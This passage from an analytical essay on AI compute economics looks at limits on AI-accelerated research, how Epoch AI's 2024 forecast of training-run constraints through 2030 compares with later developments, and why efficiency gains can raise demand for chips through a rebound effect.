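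By the same formula, if a shortage halved the computation for experiments, researchers could keep up the rate of discovery by doing twice as much work. That looks achievable if AI already multiplies their work by ten. But such a multiplier has a ceiling as long as people still have to do some of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives it for the case of unlimited computation:

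research capacity ≤ human capacity ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 100-fold when σ is 0.5, but only about 10-fold when σ is close to zero.

METR's estimate also changes the halved-growth scenario. Suppose Anthropic's computation grows fivefold per year and better methods have doubled its overall pace from the 15-fold baseline. If the growth of computation then halved, Anthropic would still progress 1.7 times as fast as before the acceleration, provided that methods didn't depend on computation. If they depended on it fully, Anthropic would fall back to its old pace. AI-assisted research could therefore offset a severe hardware slowdown, if the acceleration lasts and is as large as METR thinks.

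### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked in 2024 how large a training run four constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images, video and audio | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
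| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would become the limit first, then chips.

The largest training runs have so far kept to the forecast's path of fourfold growth per year. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Fourfold annual growth from there gives about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for September 2026, and Our World in Data lists GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10²⁶. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would now take growth of about 3.5-fold per year.

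Epoch AI expected single data center sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest known data center, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, probably already needs about 1.6 gigawatts. This estimate uses Epoch AI's allowance of 1,700 watts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, and assumes that newer chips do 1.6 times as much arithmetic per watt. Chips' energy efficiency has also improved faster than Epoch AI assumed, by about 40% per year instead of 28%.

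**Chips.** Under the central forecast, one company's training would need the equivalent of 100 million H100s. If that company had a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to reach 500 million. NVIDIA's sales suggest a total of very roughly 19 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 1.9-fold per year. It has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, though more slowly of late. Epoch AI correctly predicted that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would hold back production. The memory shortage in 2026 has been more conspicuous than the forecast's ranking of limits suggested, but the forecast was about 2030, and power could still become the tighter limit.

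A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion to be available, counting images, video and repeated passes, so data could run short at the low end of that range. Outsiders are least able to judge this part of the forecast. The lowest estimate of the latency limit is still more than 3,000 times the size of the largest run.

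The forecast covered only what is technically feasible and left open whether companies would pay for it.

### Why cheaper AI can increase demand for chips

If a new method lets a chip answer three times as many questions, the world needs a third as many chips for the same questions. It needs more chips than before if the lower price leads people to ask more than three times as many. Economists call this a rebound effect, and William Stanley Jevons described it for coal and steam engines in 1865. If use grows in proportion to price^(−ε), an efficiency gain of g that sellers pass on in full changes the number of chips needed by:

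g^(ε − 1)

For a threefold gain, ε = 0.5 cuts the need for chips by 42%, while ε = 1.5 raises it by 73%.

As AI gets cheaper, its use seems to grow by a larger factor than prices fall. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Yet *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) shows that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue can rise while prices fall only if use grows enough to more than offset the lower prices.

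Some of this growth would have happened without lower prices, because the models also improved and customers moved to more expensive ones. Nobody has measured ε cleanly, but savings can clearly create new demand. An agent that works for hours and reads millions of tokens is worth running only if tokens are cheap. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. AI developers are heavy users themselves, and OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. Developers can also move any chips they save in serving customers to experiments or the next training run.

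In the short run, factories can't make many more chips, however high demand is. Efficiency gains let existing chips do more useful work, which raises the price companies will pay for each chip. Efficiency can therefore make up for much of what a hardware shortage would otherwise prevent AI from accomplishing, but it doesn't make chips any less scarce or expensive.
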